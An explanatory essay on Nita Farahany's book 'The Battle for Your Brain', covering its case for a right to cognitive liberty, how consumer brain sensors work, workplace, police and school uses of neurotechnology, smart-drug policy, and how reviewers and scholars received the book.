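# Nita Farahany's "The Battle for Your Brain": argument, structure and reception

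## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*The Battle for Your Brain*, subtitled *Defending the Right to Think Freely in the Age of Neurotechnology*, is a book for general readers by Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University. St. Martin's Press published it in March 2023. Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nervous system, and the software that interprets the recordings. Farahany argues that such devices are about to become ordinary consumer goods, that the data they collect will reach companies, employers and governments, and that people need a human right to "cognitive liberty" before this happens. She had worked on the problem for more than a decade. In two 2012 law review articles, *Incriminating Thoughts* and *Searching Secrets*, she concluded that neither the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars forced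 self-incrimination, nor the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches, was likely to stop the police from getting information from a suspect's brain.

### What the sensors pick up

Neurons signal to one another with tiny electric currents. A single neuron's current is too weak to detect from outside the head, but when hundreds of thousands fire together, they produce a voltage of tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the scalp. Electroencephalography (EEG) records that voltage through electrodes on the scalp, forehead or ear. The voltage rises and falls in rhythms, which researchers sort by frequency. *Neurosearches* (Roth, 2024), a law review note on brain data in police work, lists the bands as delta (below 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 20, though many laboratories put the top at 30). Alpha waves are strongest when a person is awake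 and relaxed with closed eyes. As the person grows drowsy, beta weakens and theta strengthens, and in deep sleep delta dominates.

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. When the brain sends a signal to move a finger, nerves carry it to the forearm, where muscle fibres discharge as they contract. Electrodes in a wristband can detect this discharge, which shows what movement the brain has signalled but very little about the mood or belief behind it. In a passage that Roth quotes, Farahany nonetheless calls EMG data "no less sensitive than raw brain data". That seems too strong for a signal about finger movements, but EMG also matters to her case because the sensors fit into a watch.

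Muscles also cause much of the trouble with EEG. Their voltages can reach thousandths of a volt, so a blink or a clenched jaw easily swamps the signal from the brain. The skull also blurs that signal, and each electrode picks up a blend from a wide area. Clinics compensate with a cap of 128 electrodes, each set in gel. Consumer earbuds and headbands have between 2 and 30 dry electrodes, and each person wears them slightly differently, as Farahany explained to the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll (2023) in *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology*.

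People can't read thoughts directly from a raw brain recording, so decoding means training an algorithm to infer them. Researchers first record people whose state they know, for example people who are rested or short of sleep, or who are looking at a face or a house. They cut the recordings into short stretches, label each one, and compute a set of numbers from it, such as the strength of each frequency band. The algorithm adjusts its internal weights until it can predict the labels from the numbers. The researchers then test it on new recordings. If it does well, a device can run it on a new wearer and give a best guess, such as "probably tired", with some rate of error. Farahany told the retired judge Paul Grimm, in Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), that newer algorithms learn to recognise blinks and twitches and use them as further clues, whereas earlier ones discarded them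 as noise.

Detecting that someone is tired is far easier than decoding a sentence they are thinking. Fatigue changes brain rhythms over much of the scalp and lasts for minutes, so a device can average out the noise, and it only has to distinguish perhaps five levels. A ten-word sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10<sup>40</sup> possible strings. Each word takes a fraction of a second, and the patterns that distinguish words are fine-grained, scattered through the brain and different from person to person. Labelled training data is also scarce, because no outsider knows what a person was silently saying. Language models help because grammar and habit rule out most of the possible strings. Farahany's example is Stephen Hawking's predictive software, for which "hole" was the most likely word after "black".

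In 2023 Farahany told Carroll that she did not expect a few surface electrodes ever to decode a detailed inner dialogue, but that he should check back in five years. She revised her view sooner, telling Judicature that the book's assurance that this was not mind reading no longer held, because researchers had since used generative AI to decode whole sentences. The study she had in mind used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in a room-sized scanner. The law professor Emily Murphy points out that an unwilling subject can defeat fMRI with small movements. The result therefore did little to change the estimate of what earbuds and headbands, the devices the book is mostly about, can decode.

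### From earbuds to a right

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Brain sensors are moving out of clinics and niche headsets into devices that people already wear.
2. People will trade brain data for convenience, as they traded their search histories.
3. No existing law gives people control over their own brains and mental experiences.
4. Liberty, as John Stuart Mill understood it, therefore needs an update that covers the brain.

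For years neurotechnology companies sold meditation headbands that few people wanted to walk around in. Farahany argues that earbuds, headphones and watches change this, because buyers get a brain sensor in a product they already wanted. Large technology companies also hope that neural signals will replace the mouse and keyboard. Once a device is controlled through the sensor, a person who refuses to share brain data can't use it.

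Farahany's evidence that people will accept the bargain is mostly analogy. For example, some of her students at Duke let hundreds of friends follow their location at all times. Yet she also told Carroll that talk of brain sensors frightens people in a way that other kinds of tracking do not, and she counts on that fear to win support across parties for a new right. Both observations can be true, but her prediction and her remedy can both succeed only if the fear fades with use yet lasts long enough for legislators to act. This is a good part of why she presses so hard for action before the devices spread.

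Farahany argues that brain data differs from a search history because people choose what they search for. In her example, a guest praises a friend's hideous mustard-yellow couch with a straight face, but a sensor still detects the disgust. A sensor could also pick up a crush or a half-formed plan to protest against an employer. People try out ideas in private before deciding which ones to accept as their own, and she thinks they would stop if others were watching.

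The book's legal premise rests largely on Farahany's work from 2012. US courts read the Fifth Amendment as protecting testimony but not physical evidence; in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) the Supreme Court accepted a compelled blood test. In *Incriminating Thoughts* Farahany imagined a murder victim who had struck one of her masked attackers on the head, and a husband who stays silent when the police question him. They could scan his brain for an injury, measure his reaction to a photograph of his wife, search his memories of that night, or elicit unspoken answers. Every method yields a physical trace, so a strict reading of the courts' distinction would allow them all. She proposed a finer scale that runs from identifying evidence to automatic, memorialized and finally uttered evidence, which includes silent replies. Even on that scale, she predicted, the privilege against self-incrimination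 would not cover identifying evidence, automatic reactions or memories that a suspect had voluntarily recorded. *Searching Secrets* found a similar gap in Fourth Amendment protection for information that the brain gives off automatically.

Unlike Farahany, Francis Shen argued in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* (2013) that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments probably do protect people against involuntary mind reading by machine, and he considered this the prevailing view among scholars. Roth shared Farahany's pessimism and went further. He assumed that a Fifth Amendment challenge would fail, and concluded that compulsory searches for brain data could survive a Fourth Amendment challenge too. Data held by a device company would be even easier to obtain, because people lose much of their protection for information they give to a business. No court had ruled on the matter when he wrote.

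The gap in legal protection is clearer for private companies. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover data from workplace wellness programmes, some of which already hand out EEG headsets. She acknowledges in McKinsey's *Author Talks* that biometric privacy laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington State may be relevant. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim that no law gives people general control than as a claim that no law applies.

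Farahany's book begins with Mill and ends with a chapter on cognitive liberty, as her colleague Jeff Ward observes in Duke Law's podcast *The Battle for Your Brain*. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", and that society may use force on him only to prevent harm to others. He could assume that nobody had access to a person's mind except through what that person said and did. Farahany wants people to be able to use neurotechnology devices, many of which she has tried for her own migraines, and she does not conclude that they should be banned.

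### The three parts of cognitive liberty

Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, founders of the non-profit Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, coined the term "cognitive liberty", and Boire began a series of essays called "On Cognitive Liberty" in 1999. They argued that no one should have to take a drug or use a device that acts on the brain, and that no state should stop people from doing so if they harm nobody else. Much of their campaign was against drug prohibition. Farahany told Judicature that she "first proposed" cognitive liberty in 2012, and part of *Incriminating Thoughts* is headed "Recognizing Cognitive Liberty", but the idea is more than a decade older. She seems to know this, since she answered "Indeed" when Wendell Wallach, her host at the Carnegie Council, recalled that Sententia had been pushing for the right some 20 years earlier. Farahany's own contribution is how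 she derives the right from human rights law.

Farahany defines cognitive liberty as the right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It allows people to examine and change their own brains and forbids others from doing so to them without consent. She includes three rights under the term, one of which, a little confusingly, is also called self-determination.

In the narrower sense, self-determination includes access to one's own brain data and the freedom to sharpen or dull one's mind, whether with drugs, devices, alcohol or education. A strong enough public interest can override it. Of the three rights, it has the weakest basis in existing law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that put much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding form, grants self-determination to "all peoples", which means groups. Farahany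 wants to interpret it as belonging to individuals too, and draws support from the right of access to information about oneself, which human rights law already recognises.

Mental privacy protects brain data and mental states from access by others. The Declaration and the Covenant both protect privacy without mentioning the mind, and Farahany regards extending that protection to the mind as obvious. Mental privacy is a relative right, meaning that governments and courts may weigh it against other interests. Carroll tested this with a hypothetical device that could tell, with 99% confidence, that someone would commit murder or become a terrorist. Farahany replied that a state might justify using it in limited national security cases, if the evidence was compelling and the alternatives were more intrusive.

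Under the Covenant, freedom of thought is absolute, whereas the ways people manifest a religion or belief can be limited. Because the right is absolute, its scope is narrow. It covers, in Farahany's words, "literally what you're thinking or seeing in your mind", and forbids others to intercept, manipulate or punish it. Lawyers have mostly treated it as a branch of religious freedom. Farahany wants the broader reading that Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, presented to the General Assembly in October 2021 after discussions with her.

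A fatigue score thus falls under mental privacy, and a silently composed sentence under freedom of thought. A flash of dislike at a politician's face falls between the two, so its protection would depend heavily on how a court classified it. Oddly, as decoding improves, more of what a device picks up moves from mental privacy, which a government's interests can outweigh, to freedom of thought, which they cannot. Farahany's answer to Carroll works for a machine that estimates a risk, but her own definition would seem to rule out a machine that read the murder plan itself, at any level of confidence.

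Farahany calls cognitive liberty a new right but says it requires no new treaty. She proposes that the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, publish a general comment, a statement of how it interprets the treaty. The comment would name cognitive liberty for the first time as a right implicit in the existing ones. It would also direct an updated reading of privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, which states have already signed up to. Farahany at first thought the updating would be enough. She told Duke Law that her approach changed because of an article on a right to claim innocence by Brandon Garrett, Jayne Huckerby and Laurence Helfer, a colleague who sits on the Committee. It persuaded her that a named right sets a norm and gives people something to rally around.

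This route is quick, but it achieves less than a treaty would because general comments, though authoritative, do not bind states as the Covenant's text does. The Covenant binds governments, so Farahany overstated the law when she told Carroll that human rights already bind corporations. The new right would apply to employers only after a national legislature or court gave it effect.

### A driver's cap

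Under Farahany's test for the workplace, an employee's brain data is off limits by default. An employer who wants to collect it must point to a law that explicitly allows the monitoring, show a compelling interest, tailor the collection narrowly to that interest, and use the data only for the stated purpose. The employee's signed consent is not enough, because changing jobs offers no escape once every employer has the same policy.

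A haulier might give its truck drivers a cap with EEG sensors in the band that turns the signal into a fatigue score from 1 to 5. To satisfy the first condition, a legislature or regulator would have to authorise this sort of monitoring; rules that only limit driving hours would not be enough. The interest is easy to show, since a driver asleep at the wheel endangers everyone on the road. Narrow tailoring is harder, because the electrodes record far more than fatigue. The software would have to extract only the score, and the company should not keep the raw recording, because someone might later infer other things from it. As to purpose, the haulier may use a score to sound an alarm or order a rest, but may not use a month of scores to decide whom to dismiss.

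On those terms Farahany finds the cap acceptable, and she told Duke Law that as a trucker she would prefer it to a camera trained on her face for the whole journey. Using the same cap to score attention in an office does not meet her test, because an employer's wish for constant focus is not a compelling interest. In interviews, though, she often speaks of a "legitimate" or "bona fide" interest, which is a much lower bar than a compelling one. Roth complains that European data protection law already lets employers satisfy it by citing a "legitimate basis" as broad as raising productivity.

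### Punishing misuse

Outside the workplace, Farahany is inclined to let people share brain data. She told McKinsey that privacy law has been a failing and misguided attempt to stem the flow of information. If people could share their recordings safely, researchers could match everyday activities with brain data from large numbers of people and learn to spot the first signs of depression or cognitive decline. She argues that the harm comes from what others do with the data, such as when an employer rejects a neurologically unusual applicant or a government looks for dissenters. She therefore thinks the law should forbid those acts, give victims a remedy, and restrict access only for certain actors, such as employers.

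The approach depends on someone being able to detect misuse. In her interview with Judicature, Farahany compared this problem to the tobacco litigation, in which the companies held much of the evidence. If an employer ignores an applicant because of a brain recording, the applicant will seldom find out why. Farahany also said in the interview that technology companies should have to obtain explicit consent for each use of brain data, which would control the flow of that data.

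## What do the chapters say about reading and changing brains?

The book has ten chapters in two parts. Part I, "Tracking the Brain", consists of "The Last Fortress", "Your Brain at Work", "Big Brother Is Listening" and "Know Thyself". Part II, "Hacking the Brain", consists of "Revving Up", "Braking the Brain", "Mental Manipulation", "Bewilder Beasts", "Beyond Human" and "On Cognitive Liberty", which contains Farahany's legal proposal. She uses "hacking" to mean any deliberate change to a brain, including changes people make to their own, so each part covers both freedoms she wants to defend and threats she wants to stop.

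Farahany told the Carnegie Council that she collected as many real cases as she could find, to show readers that this was not science fiction. By 2023, some of the cases were much better documented than others. Some come from published experiments, others from newspapers or companies' descriptions of their own products.

### A wristband at Wharton

Farahany wrote her first proposal for the book in 2012, when companies such as No Lie MRI and Cephos were offering brain scans to criminal defendants as lie detector tests. She put it aside because the threat still seemed distant, as she explained in Voices of VR's *"Battle for Your Brain" Author Nita Farahany on Establishing Cognitive Liberty*. A talk at the Wharton business school in 2018 changed her mind. Macmillan's extract from chapter 1, *The Last Fortress*, opens with that talk.

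The speaker was Josh Duyan, chief strategy officer of the start-up CTRL-labs. He complained that human hands are "limited and clumsy output devices" and presented a wristband that used EMG to replace them. The company's favourite demonstration used Chrome's offline dinosaur game. A player presses a key to make the dinosaur jump, while the software learns which nerve signals accompany the press. Eventually the dinosaur jumps whether or not the player presses the key. In other demonstrations, wearers wrote 40 words a minute, about as fast as an average typist, while people speak at 140 to 160.

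Farahany expected Apple to buy CTRL-labs, but Meta bought it in September 2019 for between $500 million and $1 billion. She takes this as the moment when large technology companies began to treat neural signals as the next keyboard, and she lists others moving the same way: Snap bought the headset maker NextMind, and Microsoft patented an EEG device that would pay users in cryptocurrency. The acquisitions show that companies were spending money on the technology, but much of her other evidence is executives describing products they hoped to sell. She writes only that Apple "has hinted" at EEG sensors in its earbuds.

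Farahany concludes that the raw recording needs protection more than the score a device displays does. She compares a company that keeps the recording to a friend who is handed a diary to read one marked passage and copies the whole book. A company that keeps the recording from a meditation headband can sell it, or search it years later for signs of Alzheimer's disease or attention deficit disorder. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that Entertech, a Chinese manufacturer, had agreed to sell large sets of brain data.

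Her most alarming evidence in the chapter is an experiment by a team under Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Volunteers played a video game through a brain-sensing headset while the researchers flashed images, including numbers and addresses, too briefly for them to notice. The players' brains responded differently to what they recognised, which let the team work out one player's bank card PIN and home address. In the book Farahany describes this as stealing. She was more careful when speaking to the Carnegie Council, explaining that the players knew they were in a study, though not about the hidden images, and that other researchers needed to repeat it "many, many times". The experiment shows that such a leak is possible, but gives little indication of how often it would work on someone playing at home.

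### The employer

In chapter 2 Farahany argues that brain monitoring has already reached the workplace. Her main example is SmartCap, an Australian company that had sold EEG sensors for hard hats and caps for more than a decade. She accepts this kind of fatigue monitoring for truck drivers, provided the employer keeps only the score. It is less clear how widely employers used it. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that more than 5,000 companies had, and Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023) gives the same number. Reason's review of the book, *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, instead refers to 5,000 "consumers", among them mining and trucking companies. Because one trucking company can employ thousands of drivers, the number is a poor guide to how many people wore the caps. Nobody wore them at one Australian mine, because the union had a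 right to approve new technology and rejected them.

The Chinese cases are larger and harder to check. According to Reason's reviewer, Farahany reports that the state electricity grid requires tens of thousands of workers to wear Entertech helmets that detect fatigue and other mental states. She has also described managers sending workers home because their readings suggested they might be disruptive. She introduced these accounts to the Carnegie Council as "reports", but told Duke Law about them without that caution. A reporter can more easily confirm that workers are wearing helmets than that the helmets measure emotion, and a manager may act on a meaningless reading.

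The chapter's example for office workers is Emotiv's MN8 earbuds, which have two EEG sensors and suggest a break when the wearer's attention flags. *Neurotech at Work* (Farahany, 2023), a companion article for the Harvard Business Review, covers the same product. At the time, information about what the earbuds could do came mostly from Emotiv. Farahany objects to employers scoring attention even if the scores are accurate, because mind-wandering lowers stress and sometimes leads to better ideas. She prefers what she calls cognitive ergonomics, in which perhaps 30 employees agree to wear sensors for a day or a week so that the company can design a less stressful office.

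Farahany made up the chapter's most persuasive example. An employee is wearing the earbuds when her boss calls to renew her contract and offers a 2% raise. The company would go to 10% to keep her, but the earbuds show that she is happy with 2%, so her boss has no reason to offer more.

If she earns $50,000, the company has saved up to $4,000 a year. In an ordinary negotiation, the boss can't be sure how she feels about his offer, so she can sound unimpressed and he may offer more in case she leaves. The earbuds show him her feelings, while she still doesn't know his limit. She put them on to help her concentrate, and she can't suppress the reaction as she could suppress a smile. Farahany thinks that "even the staunchest freedom-of-contract libertarian" would doubt that this is fair.

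The example works so well because it requires only a crude signal of pleasure, not mind reading. But an employee can be pleased with an offer of 2% and still intend to ask for 6%, so the boss would be guessing at what she will accept. The signal might also be noise. Neither possibility helps the employee much, because a boss who trusts the earbuds will stop at 2% either way.

### Police and schools

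Farahany's parents came to the United States from Iran, and after the fall of the Shah the new authorities arrested her mother's brother, who had served in the military. Her family often talked about how governments misuse surveillance, she recalled in the Kanebridge News interview *When Your Boss Is Tracking Your Brain*. Chapter 3 discusses what states can do with neurotechnology.

Her police example is iCognative, a test sold by the American company Brainwave Science. It relies on the P300, a rise in voltage at the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that stands out as familiar or significant. An examiner picks a detail from the police file that only the culprit and the investigators should know, such as the murder weapon, and shows the suspect a picture of it among pictures of similar objects. An innocent person should respond to all the pictures alike, so a stronger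 response to the real weapon suggests that the suspect recognizes it. This response occurs before the suspect can consciously control it.

In the Dubai murder case that The New York Review of Books retells from the book, investigators tested several possible suspects in this way. Farahany writes that a photograph of the weapon "purportedly" set off the recognition pattern in one of them, who then confessed. She is right to be cautious, because a guilty man who believes a machine has caught him may confess whatever the machine recorded, so the confession doesn't validate the test. An innocent man might also recognise the weapon if it was a tool from his workplace. Brainwave Science also has a stake in the story. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that US investigators have rarely used such tests but that many police departments abroad still use them.

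The same chapter also covers identification. People who silently sing the same song produce different brain activity, and governments are investing in using that difference as a password. A person logging in cooperates with the device, unlike a suspect.

The evidence is better for schools. BrainCo, an American company, sold EEG headsets to schools in China, and in 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported on a fifth-grade class that wore them. The headsets sent attention scores to the teacher, the parents and the state, and some children said their parents punished them for low scores. At a later event, recorded in Stanford Law School's *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom*, Farahany asked the audience to "set aside for a moment if it even showed any real data". She thinks the harm comes from a child believing that the state is watching her brain. That is convincing, but it means that a headset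 with no working sensors would do the same harm, and a law that protected only brain data would not prevent it.

Her claim about political loyalty has the weakest support. In the book she writes that "a recent report claims" that the Chinese government analyses faces and brain waves to see whether people are attentive to political education. In interviews she described this as testing for loyalty to the party. But attention doesn't show agreement, since a bored loyalist would do worse on such a test than an alert dissident.

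### One's own brain data

In chapter 4, by contrast, Farahany argues that people should have direct access to their own brain data, without a doctor or regulator deciding whether they can cope with it. Her example is an EEG device from the South Korean company iMediSync, which markets it as detecting early signs of Alzheimer's disease with 90% accuracy. She also looks forward to headsets that could warn of an epileptic seizure up to an hour ahead, or detect the first electrical changes that a brain tumour causes.

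Farahany doesn't want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to restrict brain sensors as it restricted home genetic tests, and she argues from precedent. American regulators once kept pregnancy tests and HIV tests out of people's homes, partly because they thought people needed a professional to explain the result. Few would defend those rules today. She also cites the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe, which sells genetic tests by post, stop marketing its health reports. Farahany, an early customer, calls the FDA's action "a tragic defeat for patient empowerment" and a threat to free speech.

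The comparison with pregnancy tests works less well for a disease that most users don't have. Suppose that 1,000 people try a device like iMediSync's, that 50 of them have early Alzheimer's, and that the device is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. It will correctly warn 45 people and wrongly warn 95. About two warnings in three will be false, and users can't find out which by waiting a few weeks, as they could with a pregnancy. This gives a regulator reason to control what a company may claim the recordings mean, but not to keep people from their own recordings. Farahany's argument doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of restriction.

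A further awkwardness is that 23andMe also appears in chapter 1 as a warning. Farahany describes how the company put 80% of its 10.7 million customers into a research database and sold access to the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in a $300 million deal. She quotes a board member who said that selling test kits was never the long game. Her two accounts are consistent, since one concerns what customers may learn about themselves and the other concerns what the company may do with that information. But in practice customers have to give the company their data to learn about themselves, and consumer brain sensors work the same way.

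### Drugs that sharpen and drugs that dull

Part II begins with cognitive enhancement. In chapter 5 Farahany defends healthy people's use of drugs such as Adderall, Ritalin and Provigil to concentrate better. She writes that if the drugs improve focus or memory, "we ought to celebrate rather than prohibit them". Much of her argument depends on whether they do.

Universities often compare using smart drugs to doping. In 2011 Duke, Farahany's employer, added unauthorised use of these drugs to its definition of cheating. Farahany replies that a sport is an artificial system defined by its rules, so a runner who breaks them by taking steroids defeats the race's only purpose. In her view, life has no such rules, and one person's success need not be another's defeat. A researcher on Ritalin who finds a treatment for a disease has helped everyone who has it.

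This is a good reply for research but a poor one for exams graded on a curve, where one student's gain does lower another's standing. A university may reasonably set rules for such exams. Farahany would do better to distinguish between competitive and productive uses of the same drug than between sport and life.

A second objection is that if enough students take smart drugs, the rest may feel they have to as well, which critics call implicit coercion. Farahany answers with Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", in which the government makes everyone equal by making strong people carry weights and interrupting the thoughts of clever ones. She had used the story before, in a debate with the philosopher Nicole Vincent that Open to Debate's *Why Banning Smart Drugs for College Students Is Impossible, Evil* (2022) describes. But Vincent's complaint was that students would lose a choice, not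 that some would do better than others. Vonnegut's government also takes away abilities people already have, which a ban on Adderall would not do.

As evidence on coercion itself, Farahany cites a 2014 study of German students, which she says found that people are no more willing to take enhancers when others do. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out that the same study concluded that drug use among peers increased willingness. The study therefore gives her mixed support at best.

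The freedom to sharpen one's mind seems to include the freedom to dull it, and in chapter 6 Farahany accepts this with limits. People may take drugs that reduce their mental capacities as long as they don't interfere with others' rights or fail in their duties, as a parent does by becoming too intoxicated to look after a child. Her main example is her own use of prescription opioids for migraine. She argues that the restrictive guidelines the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued in 2016 left many patients in pain. According to the figures she uses, only 8 to 12% of people who take prescribed opioids for chronic pain become addicted. She doesn't go nearly as far as Sententia and Boire, who tied cognitive liberty to a campaign against drug prohibition, though her principle seems to support most of their position.

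### Selling to the brain

Chapter 7 is about how other people influence us. Neuromarketing companies pay volunteers to wear EEG headsets, often at home, while they watch advertisements. The recording shows roughly when attention drops or when a viewer seems bored or disgusted, and the advertiser edits the advertisement until the response improves. Companies do this because they think brain activity predicts purchases better than questionnaire answers do. A friendlier use is the headset that L'Oréal and Emotiv offered shoppers to help them choose a perfume, though the evidence that it finds "their perfect scent" comes from a press release.

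Farahany is relaxed about neuromarketing. Some critics object that it bypasses the conscious mind. She answers that people have only one mind, which conscious and unconscious influences are always shaping together, so there is no separate unconscious mind for advertisers to reach. She also argues that the technique mostly helps companies give people what they want. She told Carroll that the situation could change once ordinary headphones contain sensors. A social media company could then show two versions of a feed to two groups and compare their brain activity without recruiting paid volunteers.

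Farahany finds "dream incubation" unacceptable. The brewer Coors could not get into the Super Bowl's halftime show, so it turned to a researcher who studied suggestibility during sleep. When volunteers stirred, they heard a soundscape or saw images of mountains and water, then fell asleep again. The next time they woke, they reported dreams of mountains and water and a refreshing feeling associated with Coors. Farahany worries that a watch could detect the same half-awake moment and signal a bedside speaker to play an advertisement.

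The Coors evidence consists of what a few people said they had dreamed, the kind of self-report that neuromarketers distrust, and Farahany mentions no effect on what anyone bought. She objects to the lack of consent and would allow the same method as a treatment for trauma. But consent alone can't separate dream advertising from neuromarketing, because people who see an advertisement refined by neuromarketing never agreed to it either, as she acknowledges. A better reason to treat the two differently is that a sleeper can't notice the advertisement or look away.

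### Weapons, implants and uploads

In chapter 8, Farahany moves from persuasion to assault. Her historical example, among the best documented in the book, is MK-Ultra, the Cold War programme in which the CIA looked for methods of mind control, gave LSD to people without their consent and put others into insulin comas. For a current example, she cites *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2020 NATO-sponsored report that describes the human mind as "a new domain of war". Much of cognitive warfare is propaganda and disinformation, which don't require neurotechnology.

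The evidence for actual brain weapons is thinner. In December 2021 the United States imposed sanctions over China's reported development of "brain-controlled weapons", but the sanctions show only what the US government alleged. Farahany also discusses Havana syndrome, the unexplained symptoms that some American officials attributed to a directed-energy attack. Even the existence of a weapon is disputed in that case.

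Farahany proposes extending the international ban on torture to technologies "intended to obliterate our personalities, identities, and mental functioning". That ban allows no exceptions, even in war. She told the Carnegie Council that governments always make military and national security exceptions to other rights, and could do so for mental privacy.

Chapter 9 starts with brain implants, for which the medical evidence is strong, although Farahany told Duke Law that only about 40 people in the world had them. Neuralink's device is the size of a quarter and has more than 1,000 electrodes. Synchron's is a mesh tube that surgeons thread through a blood vessel, so they don't have to open the skull. Synchron reported in January 2023 that four paralysed patients had used it for more than a year to send messages, shop and manage their money. Farahany also describes an experiment in which researchers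 passed visual information from the brains of two people to a third person in a different room.

Farahany then turns to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. If an implant could map the whole structure of a brain, including the traces that memories leave, a computer might run the copy after the body had died. She takes this possibility seriously as an extension of self-determination. No experiment in 2023 came anywhere near it. An implant that lets a patient send a text message detects only a few intended movements, while an upload would need everything the brain stores. Even if the copy were perfect, it would be unclear whether the person had survived or had only been duplicated.

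## How did reviewers and scholars respond?

Reviewers mostly praised the book, though not always for the same chapters. On 17 March 2023, three days after publication, Science ran a one-page review, *Achieving cognitive liberty*, by José M. Muñoz, a researcher at the University of Navarra and Massachusetts General Hospital. Global Privacy Law Review, a journal for lawyers, also reviewed the book. A review apparently from The Wall Street Journal, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, called the possibilities Farahany describes "both practical and utopian, thrilling and disturbing".

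Publishers Weekly's reviewer found the book "levelheaded" and welcomed a change from the usual "dystopian pessimism". Kirkus Reviews was more mixed, calling it "occasionally scattershot yet insightful". Its reviewer thought the material on transhumanism had little to do with Farahany's thesis, and described the UN statements she relies on as "admirable if unenforceable". Both reviews made brain sensors sound more common than they were. Publishers Weekly's reviewer counted Fitbits as neurotechnology. Kirkus reported that 1 in 5 Americans now carries a personal neurotech device, but Farahany's figure is for wearables in general, most of which count steps or measure a pulse.

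Two longer reviews discussed the argument in more detail. Ronald Bailey reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2023 and called it "a superb introduction". Later that year, Sue Halpern wrote about it in "The Bull's-Eye on Your Thoughts", an essay in the 60th Anniversary Issue of The New York Review of Books.

The reviewers shared Farahany's concern about surveillance. Halpern called the right Farahany proposes "both prescient and urgent" as a protection for workers, and she recounted one of the book's more unsettling interviews. Howard Chizeck, an electrical engineer at the University of Washington, told Farahany that the operator of a brain-controlled game could flash pictures of gay and straight couples and work out a player's sexual orientation from the player's reactions. The operator could also use pictures of candidates to work out the player's politics, then sell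 that information to pollsters. Bailey wanted the book to say more about such dangers. He thought Farahany treated implants mainly as tools that their owners control, and he worried about governments searching people's memories and hackers changing them.

### Smart drugs

The two reviewers disagree about cognitive enhancement. Bailey thinks Farahany "blasts apart the specious claim" that taking Adderall to study is like doping in sport, but he complains that she doesn't take her argument far enough. She doesn't mention the opioid users who died of overdoses after prescription limits drove them to the black market, and he believes that drug prohibition violates the cognitive liberty of recreational users who harm nobody. His position is closer to Sententia and Boire's than to Farahany's.

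Halpern thinks Farahany's position is defensible "only if self-determination outweighs science". Halpern cites a 2018 study in which Adderall failed to improve healthy students' reading comprehension or fluency and impaired their working memory. Researchers from Cambridge and Melbourne later found that people on Adderall, Ritalin or modafinil (the drug in Provigil) were more motivated, but the quality of their effort fell, which cancelled the gain. An informal review of twenty years of modafinil research found benefits for people with cognitive deficiencies, but no general improvement for students or for adults in fast-paced jobs. Halpern is no more impressed by microdosing (taking barely perceptible amounts of a psychedelic). In a 2019 study of 263 microdosers, people expected far larger benefits than microdosers reported.

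Farahany has a partial answer, since she wrote that we ought to celebrate smart drugs "to the extent that" they work. Even if they don't, it doesn't follow that anyone should prohibit them. Halpern concedes this when she compares taking an understudied drug to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Halpern's evidence weakens Farahany's other argument, that everyone gains when a researcher on Ritalin finds a treatment for a disease, but not her claim that adults may decide for themselves.

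Halpern also doubts that making the drugs available to everyone would be fair, because they affect people differently. But University of Nottingham researchers she cites report that modafinil helps people at the lower end of the cognitive range and impairs those already at their best. If that is right, equal access would narrow the gap between students, which supports Farahany's argument about fairness but weakens her argument for enhancement.

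### What the German students said

Farahany and Halpern draw opposite conclusions about peer pressure from the same study of German students. For *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (2014), Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues surveyed 2,877 students at four universities in January 2011. Each student read a short description of a woman preparing for an exam and considering a drug to help her memorise more. The researchers randomly varied eight details, including the price, the side effects, and whether none, half or all of her friends used such drugs. Students then answered the question "Would you consume the drug if you were in her position?" on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour).

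Halpern read the study correctly. Students whose description said that half their friends used the drugs were 29% more willing to take them than students whose description said that none did, and those told that all their friends did were 32% more willing. Farahany's claim that people are "no more willing" when others take enhancers is therefore wrong. She was right that disapproval puts people off, since very strong criticism from others lowered willingness by 29%. She may have been thinking of a different finding, that suggestions from others to try the drugs made no measurable difference.

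The effect is real but small. A 32% rise from an average answer of 1.08 comes to about 0.3 points on the scale, and 65.3% of the students refused outright. The students were also judging an imaginary drug. Sattler and colleagues point out that friends' use may influence people without pressuring them, because they may take it as a sign that a drug is safe or morally acceptable. Interviews come closer to what worries Halpern. In *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities* (2017), a student says he would feel more inclined to take the drugs if he were the only one of five friends who didn't.

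Disapproval might limit peer pressure without a ban, since in the same figures strong disapproval reduced willingness to take the drugs by nearly as much as universal use raised it. Sattler and colleagues propose that universities write a rule against the drugs into their honour codes, which is the kind of rule Farahany opposes at Duke.

### A right that people can give away

Halpern's other main objection is that "rights do not protect us from ourselves if we are willing to waive them". She doubts that anyone should swap brain data for access to a website. Michael McConnell, the law professor who hosted Farahany at Stanford Law School, raised the same problem. He said that fifty years ago people would have demanded laws against a machine that recorded everywhere they went, but they now consent to one because location services are convenient. He expects them to give up cognitive liberty just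 as freely.

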